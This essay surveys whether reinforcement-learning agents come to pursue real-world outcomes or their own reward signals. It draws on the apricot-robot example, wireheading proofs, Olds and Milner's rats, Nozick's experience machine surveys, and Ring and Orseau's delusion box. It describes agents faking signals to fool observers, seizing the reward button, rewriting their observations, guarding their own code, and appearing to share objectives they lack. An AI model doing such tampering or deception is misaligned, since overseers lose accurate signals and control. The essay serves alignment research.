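# What makes a learned agent care about the world rather than its own signals

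## The question and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. After the agent acts, a number called the reward records how well things went, and an algorithm adjusts the agent so that high rewards become more frequent. The person who sets up the training usually wants some result in the world, such as a clean floor or software without bugs. The agent receives only signals that should indicate that result, such as a camera image or a judge's approval.

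The same training can therefore produce two kinds of agent: one that pursues the result and is not satisfied by a faked signal, and one that pursues the signal however it comes about. They behave alike until they get a chance to change the signal without changing the world. Which kind a training process produces, and why, is an open question. People have studied it using methods ranging from thought experiments to tests on commercial language models.

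### An apricot on a plate

Suppose a designer wants a robot to put one apricot on a plate. The robot's two inputs are video from a camera pointed at the room and a reward from a human observer, who presses a button on seeing an apricot on the plate. The example comes from *Environmental goals*, an undated page on Arbital, a website that explained ideas in AI alignment.

The robot could come to pursue the apricot itself, a certain picture on its camera, the arrival of the reward, or the observer's belief that an apricot is there. In ordinary training, the robot has an arm and a bowl of fruit, it cannot reach the button or the camera, and nothing else in the room looks like an apricot. Putting an apricot on the plate therefore achieves all four aims, and no other action achieves any of them. Robots with different aims would make the same movements and collect the same reward, so training would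 not favor one aim over another.

Once the robot can do more, it can achieve some of these aims without the others. Arbital lists several ways this could happen. The robot might make low-effort fakes that fool the observer, take over the button, alter the link between the button and its own input, or seize the input channel. Which aims each trick achieves depends on which part of the chain it affects. In the table below, the observer stands in the room and looks at the plate directly.

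| What the robot does | Apricot on plate | Observer believes it | Camera shows it | Reward arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puts a real apricot on the plate | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Puts a convincing wax apricot on the plate | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Holds a photograph in front of the camera | no | no | yes | no |
| Presses the button itself | no | no | no | yes |

A diverging case is a situation that offers the signal without the state it should indicate. Different cases reveal different things about what a robot pursues. Wax fruit distinguishes a robot that pursues apricots from the other three, but it doesn't distinguish those three from each other. The photograph identifies the robot that pursues the picture, and the button identifies the one that pursues the reward. Identifying the robot that pursues the observer's opinion requires a stranger case, such as one where the robot persuades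 the observer by telephone while the button is unplugged.

Arbital also restates the story in variables. Let $E_1$ be 1 when an apricot is on the plate, and let $R$ be the reward. Other variables, $E_{m+1}$ to $E_n$, describe things like wax fruit and rewired buttons. During a first phase, the designer restricts the robot's actions so that these stay at zero, and while they do, $R = E_1$. Once the designer lifts the restriction, some non-zero values of the extra variables yield reward even when $E_1$ is 0, and do so more easily. Arbital predicts that a robot under current training methods would first learn to produce apricots and later learn the easier route, though nobody had tested this when the page was written. The prediction assumes that the robot keeps learning from $R$ after the restriction lifts, so it doesn't cover a robot whose training had stopped beforehand.

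### The loop between agent and environment

Textbooks describe the robot's situation as a loop. At each step, the agent receives an observation (the camera image) and a reward (1 or 0, according to the button), then takes an action (a movement of the arm). The environment, meaning everything outside the agent, changes in response and produces the next observation and reward. The world state is the actual condition of the environment, such as whether a real apricot is on the plate, regardless of what the agent's signals indicate. *A Succinct Summary of Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes this state as generally private from the agent.

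The policy is the rule that maps what the agent has seen to what it does. The robot's policy turns past pictures, rewards and movements into the next movement. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines the agent itself as such a rule, a function from histories of actions and observations to probabilities over actions.

Because the world state is hidden, a capable agent needs some internal summary of what it is likely to be. This is the belief state. In the mathematical framework that Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, brought over from operations research, it has an exact form, which *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives as a probability distribution over the true states of the environment. After taking action $a$ and receiving observation $o$, the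 agent moves from belief $b$ to a new belief $b'$:

$$b'(s') \propto O(o \mid s', a)\sum_s T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)$$

Here $T$ is the probability that the action leads from state $s$ to state $s'$, and $O$ is the probability of the observation if $s'$ is the new state. Suppose a bowl holds nine real apricots and one wax copy, and the robot has put one of the ten on the plate at random. The picture looks the same either way, so the belief state is 0.9 for real and 0.1 for wax. The robot then squeezes the fruit. If a real apricot gives 95% of the time and a wax one 5% of the time, and this one gives, the probability that it is real rises to 0.855/(0.855 + 0.005), or about 0.994. The squeeze is useful to a robot that pursues apricots but not to one that pursues the picture.

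The squeeze also shows that a policy can aim at something other than signals, even though it computes its choices only from signals. The robot can use pictures and pressure readings to find out about the fruit, and can turn down a perfect picture when its belief state gives a low probability that there is an apricot behind it.

Much of the field's usual notation hides the distinction. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview, starts with separate symbols for the world state, the observation and the agent's internal state, and then notes that researchers often assume the observation reveals the world state and use one letter for all three. That notation represents the apricot and its picture as the same object, so it can't be used to ask which one the robot pursues.

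### The objective the designer writes and the goal the policy learns

Discussions of learned agents often conflate the objective the designer wrote into the algorithm with the goal the trained policy ends up with.

The written objective of a typical reinforcement-learning algorithm is to maximise the sum of future rewards, counting later ones for less. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues point out in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that the reward is itself one of the system's percepts. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) distinguish the intended reward $R^*(s)$, which depends on the world state, from the implemented reward $\tilde{R}(o)$, which depends only on the observation.

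They then prove that the implemented reward favours manipulating the signal over honest work. Let rewards run from 0 to 1. Suppose one action, available in every state, manipulates the signal so that the expected reward is always 1, while honest work earns at most $r$ per step on average, with $r$ below 1. With a discount factor $\gamma$, an agent that manipulates at every step collects $1/(1-\gamma)$ in total. An agent that does one honest step first collects at most $r + \gamma/(1-\gamma)$. The difference is at least $1 - r$, which is positive for any $\gamma$. If the robot drops one apricot in ten, so that $r$ is 0.9, it gets at least 0.1 more reward by pressing the button itself. The proof assumes that manipulation always works, always remains available and carries no penalty.

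Even where the assumption holds, the proof identifies the policy that scores highest on the written objective, and training may produce a different one. Training strengthens whatever the agent was doing when reward arrived, without comparing all possible policies, so it cannot have reinforced pressing the button in a robot that never reached it. Such a robot might learn to follow apricots, or to follow round orange patches in the picture. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) makes the same point about optimisation in general. A search over a space rich enough to contain agents may find one whose aim differs from the search's objective, and that agent would have an incentive to appear to share the objective.

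The mismatch can go in either direction. A designer may write an objective about reward and get a robot that cares about apricots, or may try to write one about apricots, have to score it through a camera, and get a robot that cares about pictures.

The two questions need different evidence. The sections on ideal agents and causal diagrams concern the written objective. The arguments there assume an agent that already maximises something and derive what it would do. These sections include the delusion box, an imagined device that lets an agent rewrite its observations before it receives them. The sections on labelled data, distant causes and the motives that training selects concern the learned goal, as do the experiments with small agents and language models. In those experiments, a grader (the automated process, model or person whose score becomes the training reward) takes the observer's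 place, and one possible outcome is reward-seeking, which means acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards. The experience machine, which comes next, concerns what people themselves care about.

### What it means for an agent to care

We can define "care" by behaviour alone. An agent cares about whichever variable its choices follow when the signal and the world state diverge. The robot has a world-directed goal if it leaves the button alone and goes on fetching fruit, and a signal-directed goal if it presses the button or settles for wax. This definition does not depend on whether the agent is conscious or feels anything.

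Yudkowsky (2016), in *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data*, proposed a test for this using strawberries and a webcam. The teacher shows the system strawberries, intending it to learn that "strawberry" refers to a particular cause of the pixels. The system may instead learn that it refers to a particular arrangement of pixels. To pass, the system must have a causal model of its environment, be able to learn concepts at any level of that model, including raw sense data, and be able to learn and pursue a goal. It must also be potentially able to spoof its own senses or make fake strawberries, and still pursue only real ones.

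The test is informative only if the robot is able to spoof. A robot that cannot reach the button, has never found out what it does, or finds that wax takes more effort to supply than fruit would put out real apricots whatever it cared about. Arbital describes a less obvious problem. If some sensor tracks the apricot perfectly and no agent can interfere with it, a robot that seems to pursue apricots may have learned to pursue that sensor's reading. The difference will show only when a more capable robot finds a way to fool the sensor.

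One case where the signal and the world diverge is also too few to show which of them an agent follows. A designer might use penalties to train the robot not to touch the button. In a remark on the Arbital page, Yudkowsky suspects that this could teach the robot to avoid only its own interference. If a stranger started playing with the button, Yudkowsky would have more hope that the robot would keep providing apricots if it had identified the apricot as the cause of its signals. An agent may also follow the world state in some cases and the signal in others, and a single label for such an agent would be misleading.

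### Olds and Milner's rats

Tampering means changing how a signal is produced. The robot can alter the reward function, as when it rewires the button, or the information that reaches it, as with the wax apricot. Tampering to receive a high reward directly is called wireheading. The word comes from science fiction (Larry Niven used "wirehead" in a 1969 novella), and the real case behind it is an experiment by Olds and Milner (1954), who reported in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* that electric current in certain parts of a rat's brain could by itself act as a reward.

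They found this by accident. James Olds was a psychologist at McGill University with little experience of surgery, and the plan was to stimulate a region of the midbrain. Norgren, a former student in Olds's laboratory, recounts in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain* (2015) that the first electrode ended up well forward of its target. The rat began returning to the spot where the current had come on. *James Olds* (Thompson, 1999) quotes at length Olds's 1956 account of what followed. The experimenters could steer the animal to almost any place in the box by rewarding each step with a small shock. They then withheld food for 24 hours and put the rat in a T-shaped maze with mash at the end of both arms and the current halfway down the right one. It stopped at the halfway point every time and never reached the food.

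The 1954 paper bases its findings on lever-pressing. Rats spent three hours with a lever that delivered current, then 30 minutes with one that did not, according to NeuWrite West's summary, *Olds & Milner, 1954*. In the 1956 account, the first animal to work a lever pressed it about every five seconds. When the experimenter cut the current, the animal pressed about seven more times and went to sleep.

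Retellings in the AI literature tend to make the story starker. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) says the rats forget to eat and sleep. The hungry rat in the maze supports the claim about eating, but the claim about sleep is harder to reconcile with the record, and much depended on where the electrode sat. Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, described a rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus that pressed the lever more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. But a rat with an electrode in the septal area, the region in the title of the 1954 paper, pressed 1,000 times an hour in one-hour sessions and only 1,000 times in total when it had the lever for a full day, which Olds took as a sign of genuine satiation. The drive was clearly strong, at least for some sites. Well-fed rats endured more painful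 shocks crossing a grid to reach the current than rats that had gone 24 hours without food would endure to reach a meal.

The maze is a diverging case in an animal. Activity in the brain's reward system normally accompanies things like food, but in the maze the rat could have the activity without the food. The comparison with a tampering agent is inexact in one respect, because the experimenters built the shortcut and the rat only had to find it.

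The rats also show why care is better defined by behaviour. Olds at first took the lever-pressing as evidence of pleasure. Later studies, reviewed in *Endogenous opioids in the olfactory tubercle and their roles in olfaction*, suggest that it reflects "wanting" but not necessarily "liking". Neuroscientists could change their view of what the rats felt and still keep the finding that the rats worked for the current.

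## The experience machine and people's answers to it

Olds's hungry rat stopped halfway to its food for an electric current, and philosophers have asked whether people would make a similar trade if the device were much better. Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, a passage from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, supposes that neuropsychologists can stimulate a person's brain so that the person seems to be writing a great novel or making a friend while floating in a tank. Customers pick two years of experiences at a time from a large library, then come out for ten minutes or ten hours to pick the next two. Inside, they don't know they are in a tank. Everyone else can plug in too, so nobody needs to stay out to look after others. Nozick asks whether the reader would plug in for life, and expects the answer to be no.

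Nozick gives three reasons for refusing to enter the machine. First, people want to do certain things, and often want the experience of doing them only because they want to do them. Second, they want to be a certain sort of person, and there is no fact about whether someone who has spent years in a tank is brave or kind. Third, many want to stay open to contact with a reality deeper than anything people can construct, and everything in the machine is man-made.

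Nozick then imagines machines that would repair these defects. A transformation machine turns customers into the sort of person they would like to be, and a result machine produces in the world any result they would have produced. Nozick is still disturbed that these machines live people's lives for them. But reluctance to use the result machine differs from reluctance to enter the tank, because someone who wants only that a disease be cured has no reason to object to a machine that cures it.

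### The argument against mental-state theories

According to mental-state theories of well-being, nothing makes a life better or worse for the person living it except how it feels from the inside. Hedonism, on which only pleasure and pain count, is the best known of them. The argument from the machine runs roughly as follows:

1. A person's life would feel better from the inside in the machine than outside it.
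2. If people cared only about how their lives feel, they would choose the machine, provided they set aside their duties to others.
3. Told to set those duties aside, the vast majority of reasonable people say they would choose reality.
4. The best explanation of that answer is that reality matters to them in itself.
5. So something besides experience matters to them.
6. The best explanation of its mattering to so many people is that it is valuable in itself, so mental-state theories are false.

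Lines 3 and 4 follow the wording of *Freebie Problem* (Weijers and Nicholls, 2018), which sets them out in order to attack them. Line 4 is the step from "people would refuse" to "something besides experience matters to them". This step is an inference to the best explanation, so any rival explanation of the refusals weakens it.

Line 6 goes further, from what people care about to what is good for them. Lorenzo Buscicchi, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, points out that this step can't be a deduction, because it doesn't follow from most people valuing wealth that everyone should. The question of what learned agents come to pursue concerns line 5, which could be true even if hedonists are right about well-being.

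### Wanting something to be so

Nozick returned to the machine in *The Examined Life* (1989) and added a case that needs no technology. A person takes pride in artistic work that critics and friends only pretend to admire. The person's partner seems faithful but has secret affairs, and the children pretend to love a parent they detest. The person never finds out and is content. Nozick thinks few people would call this a wonderful life or want it for their children. The person believes these things are real, takes pleasure in them for that reason, and "wants them to be so".

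The case separates two desires that are easy to confuse. A parent's desire to be loved is satisfied only if the children love them, while the desire to believe they are loved requires only the belief. In ordinary families the children's love causes the belief, so both desires are satisfied or frustrated together. The deceived parent has only the belief. The reverse happens when a parent is wrongly convinced that their devoted children don't love them.

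The deceived parent's contentment doesn't reveal whether the parent wants to be loved or only to believe it, because people can respond to a fact only if they believe it. A choice made in advance can reveal the desire if the person foresees that the belief will be false. Nozick's question allows for this because he asks it before the customer enters the tank and forgets. Willingness to check is another clue. A parent who wants the love has a reason to open a suspicious letter, while one who wants only the belief has a reason to leave it unopened. Similarly, squeezing the apricot was useful only to a robot that pursued apricots.

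A defender of mental-state theories might answer that people want the feeling of being in touch with reality. Nozick replies that the machine could supply that feeling too.

### Status quo bias

Nozick relied on readers' reactions to his 1974 scenario. Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!*, gave it to 79 first-year marketing and philosophy students, and 66 of them (84%) preferred reality. Line 3 therefore held for this group, and the dispute has mostly been about line 4.

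The most discussed rival explanation is status quo bias, an inappropriate preference for things to stay as they are. Samuelson and Zeckhauser first demonstrated it in controlled experiments in 1988. According to a replication by Xiao, Lam and colleagues, Samuelson and Zeckhauser gave people hypothetical decisions in two versions, one that presented all the options on equal terms and one that presented an option as the status quo. Plugging in for life is about as large a change as anyone could make, so a person with this bias might refuse even if they didn't care about reality. Weijers argued in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* that status quo bias best explains why most people refuse to plug in.

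Felipe De Brigard tested the idea in 2010 by reversing the starting point. He asked undergraduates with no background in philosophy to imagine learning that their whole life so far had been a computer program, and to choose whether to unplug. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that 54% of those told nothing about their real life wanted to return to it, compared with 13% of those told they were really in a maximum-security prison and 50% of those told they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco. De Brigard concluded that people value the life they have, virtual or not. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), he still defends that view and adds that users of virtual environments such as Second Life find meaning in simulated experiences.

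These results are weaker evidence than they first appear. Each group had 24 students, so the gap between 54% and 50% is a single person. The prison result is hard to interpret because the real life on offer was also miserable, yet Buscicchi cites the 13% as the effect of the reversal without mentioning the prison. The fairest comparison is the group told nothing about their real lives, and about half of those students were willing to give up the only life they knew for an unknown real one. If they had cared only about keeping the status quo, they would have stayed in the machine. The reversal also doesn't remove status quo bias, but makes it favor staying in the machine.

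Weijers instead tried to balance the starting point between the machine and reality. The students read about a stranger, Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and who had nearly all of his most enjoyable experiences in the machine. Boris must now choose one permanently, and he will forget having chosen. Of 77 students asked what would be best for Boris, ignoring effects on other people, about 55% said the machine.

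The shift from 16% in favor of the machine to 55% has several causes. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, compared intermediate versions of the scenario. Removing distracting details from Nozick's story raised support for the machine by 16 percentage points, choosing for a stranger rather than oneself added another 12, and giving the stranger a half-and-half history added a final 12. The last change targets status quo bias most directly. Choosing for a stranger should weaken the bias too, but it also changes the question, because a student can think the machine would be best for the stranger and still personally want real friends. Löhr (2018), in *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, cites a finding that some participants who rejected the machine for themselves would still advise a stranger to enter it.

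In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) objected that Boris's machine life is far more enjoyable than his real one. Someone could value reality for its own sake and still think that so much extra pleasure outweighs it. Rowland therefore rewrote the story so that both lives were equally long and equally happy, and gave it to 81 people recruited online. Seventy-three chose reality for Boris. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had either ticked the wrong box or assumed, against the instructions, that the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

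Critics say this design has a "freebie problem". Boris gives up nothing by choosing reality in Rowland's version, so anyone with the slightest doubt about hedonism should choose it, just in case. Buscicchi adds that Rowland offered no box for "the lives are equally good" and regards this as a severe flaw. Rowland had an answer to this second objection, since respondents explained their choices and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. But the freebie problem remains, so Rowland's result is good evidence that people don't treat the two lives as equivalent, but poor evidence of how much they would give up for the real one.

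### Family, friends and faulty equipment

The philosopher Basil Smith interpreted De Brigard's results differently. People who leave the machine lose everyone they know, and, as Weijers summarizes Smith's point, wanting to keep existing relationships may be rational rather than a bias.

Weijers asked two groups of American adults, recruited online, whether permanently entering a personal experience machine would be best for them, ignoring the effects on others. In the machine they would meet no real people but would enjoy "enhanced versions" of all their favorites. Of the 140 people in the first group, 42% chose the machine. The 101 people in the second group read the same story but were also told that their family and friends had all entered machines of their own and would be out of reach either way. In that group, 68% chose the machine.

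Weijers takes this as evidence against the value of reality, which seems to lose about half its appeal once family is gone. It does count against the idea that people value reality as such. But the machine in the first story already offered perfect imitations of the respondents' families, and 58% turned it down. If many of them did so to keep the actual people, they cared about something that no imitation supplies, which is enough for line 5. Some, though, may have refused because they couldn't set aside their sense of duty, as they were supposed to.

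Distrust of the machine is a simpler explanation for part of the result. In the 2014 study, 34% of the students who refused Nozick's machine gave reasons that contradicted the story, such as a worry that it would malfunction. Without those students, about 44 of the remaining 57 still refused, or 77%. This calculation assumes that the stated reasons were the real ones, but Weijers warns that people may not know why they chose as they did. Löhr found similar failures of imagination in 46% of the philosophers who chose reality and 39% of the laypeople who did.

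In 2018, Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven tried to make the scenario less strange by replacing the machine with a pill. In their surveys, 29% of respondents would accept the machine and 53% would take the pill. Buscicchi doubts that the two are comparable, because the pill changes how people feel about the world but not how they perceive it. The machine is like falsifying the apricot robot's camera picture, while the pill is like raising its reward. Someone who takes the pill still sees real friends and can act on their behalf, so a person could accept it and still care whether those friends exist.

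A machine that supplies pleasure without a simulated world is closer to the electrode in the rat than the experience machine is. In a survey at a Chinese university, Inglis (2021) described a future in which every sentient being is connected to such a machine and feels a constant high like that of heroin. Only 5.3% of respondents thought it a good future to aim for. But the question was about everyone's future, so respondents may have been morally condemning the arrangement rather than reporting what they would want for themselves.

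### Preferences that past pleasure produced

Another hedonist reply accepts that people understood the story and answered sincerely. Matthew Silverstein argued in 2000 that pleasure shapes how every desire forms, including the desire for reality. On this view, people learn from experience that real friends and real successes bring pleasure and that illusions end in disappointment. They come to prefer reality, and they keep that preference even in an imaginary case where it would not bring them more pleasure.

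Buscicchi answers that most people, when asked, choose the option with less pleasure, which is a counterexample to the claim that only pleasure moves them. To save the claim, a hedonist has to assume, without independent evidence, that an unconscious desire for pleasure lies behind the conscious preference. Buscicchi allows that some people may refuse the machine because the thought of plugging in is unpleasant now, just as some put off the dentist although going would benefit them. Nozick told people to disregard that unpleasantness, and nobody has measured how many refuse because of it.

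The hedonist's reasoning also has a gap, because how a desire arose doesn't determine what would satisfy it. A gardener may have come to care about roses because they gave pleasure, and still not be satisfied by hallucinated ones. If past pleasure taught people to want real friends, they now want real friends. Silverstein's story would then describe a creature that learned from a signal and ended up with a world-directed goal.

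### How far the answers bear on learned agents

People learn partly from reward, and many report aims that a perfect illusion would not satisfy. Learning from reward therefore doesn't seem to guarantee a goal that is only about reward. This conclusion requires only that the rival explanations fail to account for some people's refusals to enter the machine, so it is easier to defend than the claim that nearly everyone prefers reality.

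This evidence rests on what people say about imaginary choices, whereas the rat in the maze had a working electrode. Smith objected that no survey can put respondents in the state of mind of someone who really faces the machine. Buscicchi thinks calm answers are better evidence about what is valuable. That may be true, but they are worse evidence about what people would do.

The surveys also don't show what produced these aims. Pleasure, inherited dispositions, upbringing and conversations with other people may all have contributed, and the experimenters varied none of them. Alex Turner has proposed a mechanism to explain why creatures trained by reward need not pursue reward, but the surveys can't test it. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard appealed to human motivation to argue that a designer could build an artificial agent with no wish to delude itself.

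## Ideal agents that can rewrite their own inputs

Hibbard was replying to *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, in which Ring and Orseau (2011) considered what several ideal agents would do if they could choose their own observations. They concluded that most would deceive themselves. An ideal agent here is a mathematical object that always takes the action its evidence favours most, however much computation that requires, so the results concern the written objective, not the goals that training produces.

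### Utility over a history, and a box that changes it

Everything the agent has done and observed so far makes up its history, $h$. A utility function $u(h)$ assigns a number to each history, and the agent tries to make the weighted total of these numbers over future steps as large as possible. The value of a history is its own weighted utility plus the expected value of whatever follows the best next action:

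$$v_t(h) = w(t,|h|)\,u(h) + \max_{a}\sum_{o}\rho(o \mid ha)\,v_t(hao)$$

Here $w$ is the weight on a history of length $|h|$, seen from time $t$, and $\rho$ is the probability the agent gives to each observation. To get these probabilities, the agent starts with a prior over every environment that a program could simulate and discards those that conflict with its history. Ring and Orseau took the design from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of a rational agent, which gives shorter programs higher prior probability. Hutter proved that AIXI is optimal and that no computer can compute it.

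Ring and Orseau then divided the world into an inner environment, which produces an observation $o^e$, and a delusion box, which turns it into the observation $o = d(o^e)$ that the agent receives. With each action, the agent both acts on the inner environment and writes the program $d$. The initial program leaves every observation unchanged. A robot that holds a photograph in front of its camera has built a crude delusion box. Ring and Orseau meant the box to represent any such shortcut, because a capable agent in the real world will probably have a lot of control over its immediate surroundings, including its sensors.

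### Three agents that use the box and one that doesn't

The reinforcement-learning agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation, and its utility is the latest reward. It can program the box to replace every reward with 1. Its only doubt is whether the box exists. Let $P(DB)$ be the probability it gives to that, and let $\bar r$ be the average reward it expects without the box. Per step, using the box is worth at least $P(DB)$. Not using it is worth at most $\bar r$ if there is a box and at most 1 if there isn't. The agent will therefore use the box once

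$$P(DB) > P(DB)\,\bar r + \bigl(1 - P(DB)\bigr), \quad\text{that is,}\quad P(DB) > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

The threshold is two thirds for an agent that earns 0.5 on average and about 0.91 for one that earns 0.9. It is higher for the second agent because that agent has less to gain from the box.

The agent switches at this threshold at the latest, because the threshold assumes that honest work would earn a perfect reward in a world without a box. If honest work earns $\bar r$ in either world and a failed attempt at the box earns nothing, the agent switches earlier, when $P(DB)$ passes $\bar r$. Neither threshold permanently prevents the switch, because both are below 1 whenever $\bar r$ is, and Ring and Orseau assume the agent has explored enough to become sufficiently sure that the box exists. Africa and Ting's proof that manipulation beats honest work covers the case where the agent is already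 certain.

The goal-seeking agent seems safer because it has no reward to forge, but its goal still depends only on what it observes. Ring and Orseau define its utility as $u(h) = g(o_1, \ldots, o_{|h|})$. The agent gets a utility of 1 when it reaches its goal, which can happen only once, and each step of delay halves the value. A robot of this kind can only have the goal of seeing an apricot on the plate, not of an apricot being there, because $g$ must give the same value to any two worlds that produce the same pictures.

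Suppose such a robot needs five steps to fetch an apricot, but the box could produce the right picture in one. Fetching is worth $2^{-5}$ and using the box is worth $P(DB) \times 2^{-1}$, so the robot uses the box once $P(DB)$ exceeds one in sixteen. If fetching also took one step, the robot would have no reason to use the box. The robot's impatience determines how soon it cheats, but it can cheat only because a picture satisfies its goal.

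The prediction-seeking agent gets a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. Each mistake rules out environments that held at least half of the agent's remaining probability, so learning an environment with a prior probability of one in 1,024 takes about ten mistakes. Learning only that the environment contains a delusion box takes fewer, because many candidate environments contain one. Once the agent believes the box exists, it programs the box to output something easy to predict and stops trying to understand the rest of the environment.

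The knowledge-seeking agent has the opposite objective. Its utility is $-\rho(h)$ at some fixed distance in the future, so it does best when its history is one it considered improbable. It looks for observations that eliminate as many candidate environments as possible. The delusion box would only return the output of a program the agent had written itself, and would hide the complicated inner environment from which it could learn more. Ring and Orseau conclude that the best agent of this kind "will not consistently use the delusion box". They argue this for a version that already knows its true environment, and expect the learning version to behave similarly.

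Hibbard (2014) adds the condition that the box must be unable to generate random observations, which would surprise the agent without teaching it anything about the inner environment. The knowledge-seeking agent's utility is still a function of its history, and it leaves the box alone because only the inner environment can supply the signals it pursues. If the box could supply surprises more easily by generating random observations, the agent might use it instead.

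Ring and Orseau suggested that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. Such an agent would solve the problem of self-deception, but it has a considerable drawback, because people usually want machines to do something other than learn. Hibbard objected that the agent's utility function is too specialised, and wanted a method that would work for many different goals. Ring and Orseau's arguments are also less rigorous than they look from the notation. They call their claims "statements" and their support "arguments", and give full proofs only where they can.

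### When the environment can alter the agent

A reinforcement-learning agent that uses the box needs to forge only its reward. It can leave its other observations intact and still see what is happening around it, so it doesn't necessarily become passive. This matters in the second half of Ring and Orseau's analysis, where the environment can rewrite the agent's code.

Ring and Orseau consider a simple case with only two possible versions of the code. The original sets every reward to 1, and the replacement makes the box output 0 forever. Reward is then 1 exactly when the original code is intact, so the best reward-maximiser behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to preserve its own code. The case is artificial, but they think the conclusion extends to realistic agents under reasonable conditions.

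The box poses a harder problem for the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents, because they must replace their view of the world to benefit from it. A goal-seeking agent might first find a safe place to use it, perhaps by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. A prediction-seeking agent has to choose between watching for danger, which causes prediction errors, and predicting perfectly while unable to see danger.

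### Judging the future by the present utility function

One response is to remove the reward and have the agent evaluate futures itself. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, called such an agent an observation-utility maximiser. A reward-maximiser predicts what its reward mechanism will output, so it predicts high rewards if it rewrites the mechanism. An observation-utility maximiser predicts the history each plan would lead to, then scores that history with its current utility function.

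Suppose a robot considers replacing its utility function with one that returns 1 for everything. It predicts that it would then sit idle beside an empty plate. The new function would give that future a perfect score, but the robot judges the future with its current function, which scores it low. The robot therefore has no motive to make the change.

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proved that an agent that chooses an action and its own next policy together never switches to another policy, provided that the environment can't read or write its program, that it discounts the future at a constant rate, and that it modifies itself only for a strict improvement. If switching were strictly better, the new policy would have to achieve more than the original at some later point. This is impossible because the original already picks the best available combination of action and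 next policy at every point.

Dewey also allowed for designers who don't know which utility function to write. The agent starts with a pool of candidates and weights each by how probable it is given the history $h$:

$$\sum_{U} P(U \mid h)\,U(h)$$

It can then learn what to value without treating reward as the thing to maximise. But if the evidence about the right function comes from people's behaviour, the agent may instead gain by manipulating people, for instance by giving them a drug that makes them want nothing but the drug.

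The more basic problem is that the function takes observations as input. If $U$ looks for apricots in the pictures, the present, unaltered $U$ gives a high score to a history in which the agent fills the box with apricot pictures. Dewey's design removes the motive to change the function but leaves the agent open to forged observations. *Agents over Cartesian world models* makes a similar distinction between agents that value their internal states, which would alter those states directly (wireheading), and agents that value their observations, which would build themselves a virtual reality. Below the threshold for $P(DB)$, Ring and Orseau's agents would look honest, as would a robot that had never found out what the button does.

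The history records the agent's actions as well as its observations, so a designer could write a $U$ that gives no credit for observations that follow a tampering action. In Ring and Orseau's setting, $U$ would only have to check one part of each action. But a robot in a kitchen could corrupt its camera picture in more ways than any designer could list. Hibbard proposed using the agent's own model of the world to recognize tampering.

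### Utility computed from a model of the world

Hibbard arrived at the idea by considering his own motives. He couldn't see his dogs, but he was confident they were in the kitchen, and because he couldn't hear them, he believed they were resting. He cared about their happiness and judged that they were reasonably happy, based on a mental model he had built from past observations. Watching a film on television would change his observations, but it would update his model of a make-believe world without changing his beliefs about the dogs.

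The artificial version has two steps. First, the agent finds the single program $q_0$ that best explains its history, balancing fit against simplicity:

$$q_0 = \operatorname{argmax}_{q} P(h \mid q)\,\rho(q)$$

The fit is the probability that the program would produce those observations. For example, if a program outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, its fit to the sequence 1, 0, 1 is $0.8 \times 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.128$. The simplicity term $\rho(q)$ halves with every extra unit of program length.

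Second, the agent computes utility from what the program represents as going on behind the observations. Let $z$ be one possible history of the program's internal states. Then

$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q_0)\, u(h, z).$$

Suppose the robot's plate holds one fruit, drawn at random from nine real apricots and one wax copy. There are then two possibilities for $z$. If a real apricot is worth 1 and a wax one 0, the utility is 0.9. Holding a photograph in front of the camera doesn't raise this utility. An accurate $q_0$ predicts that the photograph will produce a perfect picture whatever is on the plate, so the picture is no evidence about the fruit.

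Knowing about the box therefore has opposite effects under the two kinds of utility. The surer Ring and Orseau's reward-maximiser is that the box exists, the more it expects to gain by using it. A model-based agent needs this knowledge to discount the box's output. Without it, the agent could mistake forged observations for real ones.

### Hibbard's two small worlds

Hibbard tested the proposal on paper, in worlds small enough to analyse completely. The first has three true-or-false variables, $s$, $r$ and $v$. At every step, $r$ takes the previous value of $s$, and $v$ takes the previous value of $r$. The new $s$ is true when exactly one of the previous $r$ and $v$ was true, except that this value flips with probability 0.01. The agent can see $s$ and $v$ but never $r$. It also has a delusion box, a switch $b$ that replaces both observations with values the agent chooses.

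During a training period, the agent aims only to learn how this world works. Its observations usually cycle through seven patterns, more than two true-or-false variables can generate. When it turns the box on for a few steps and off again, the cycle usually resumes at the point it would have reached without the box. The position in the cycle must therefore be stored somewhere other than in the observations. Hibbard wrote a program that tried 1,458 candidate worlds of the shortest possible form and found that only the true rules fitted.

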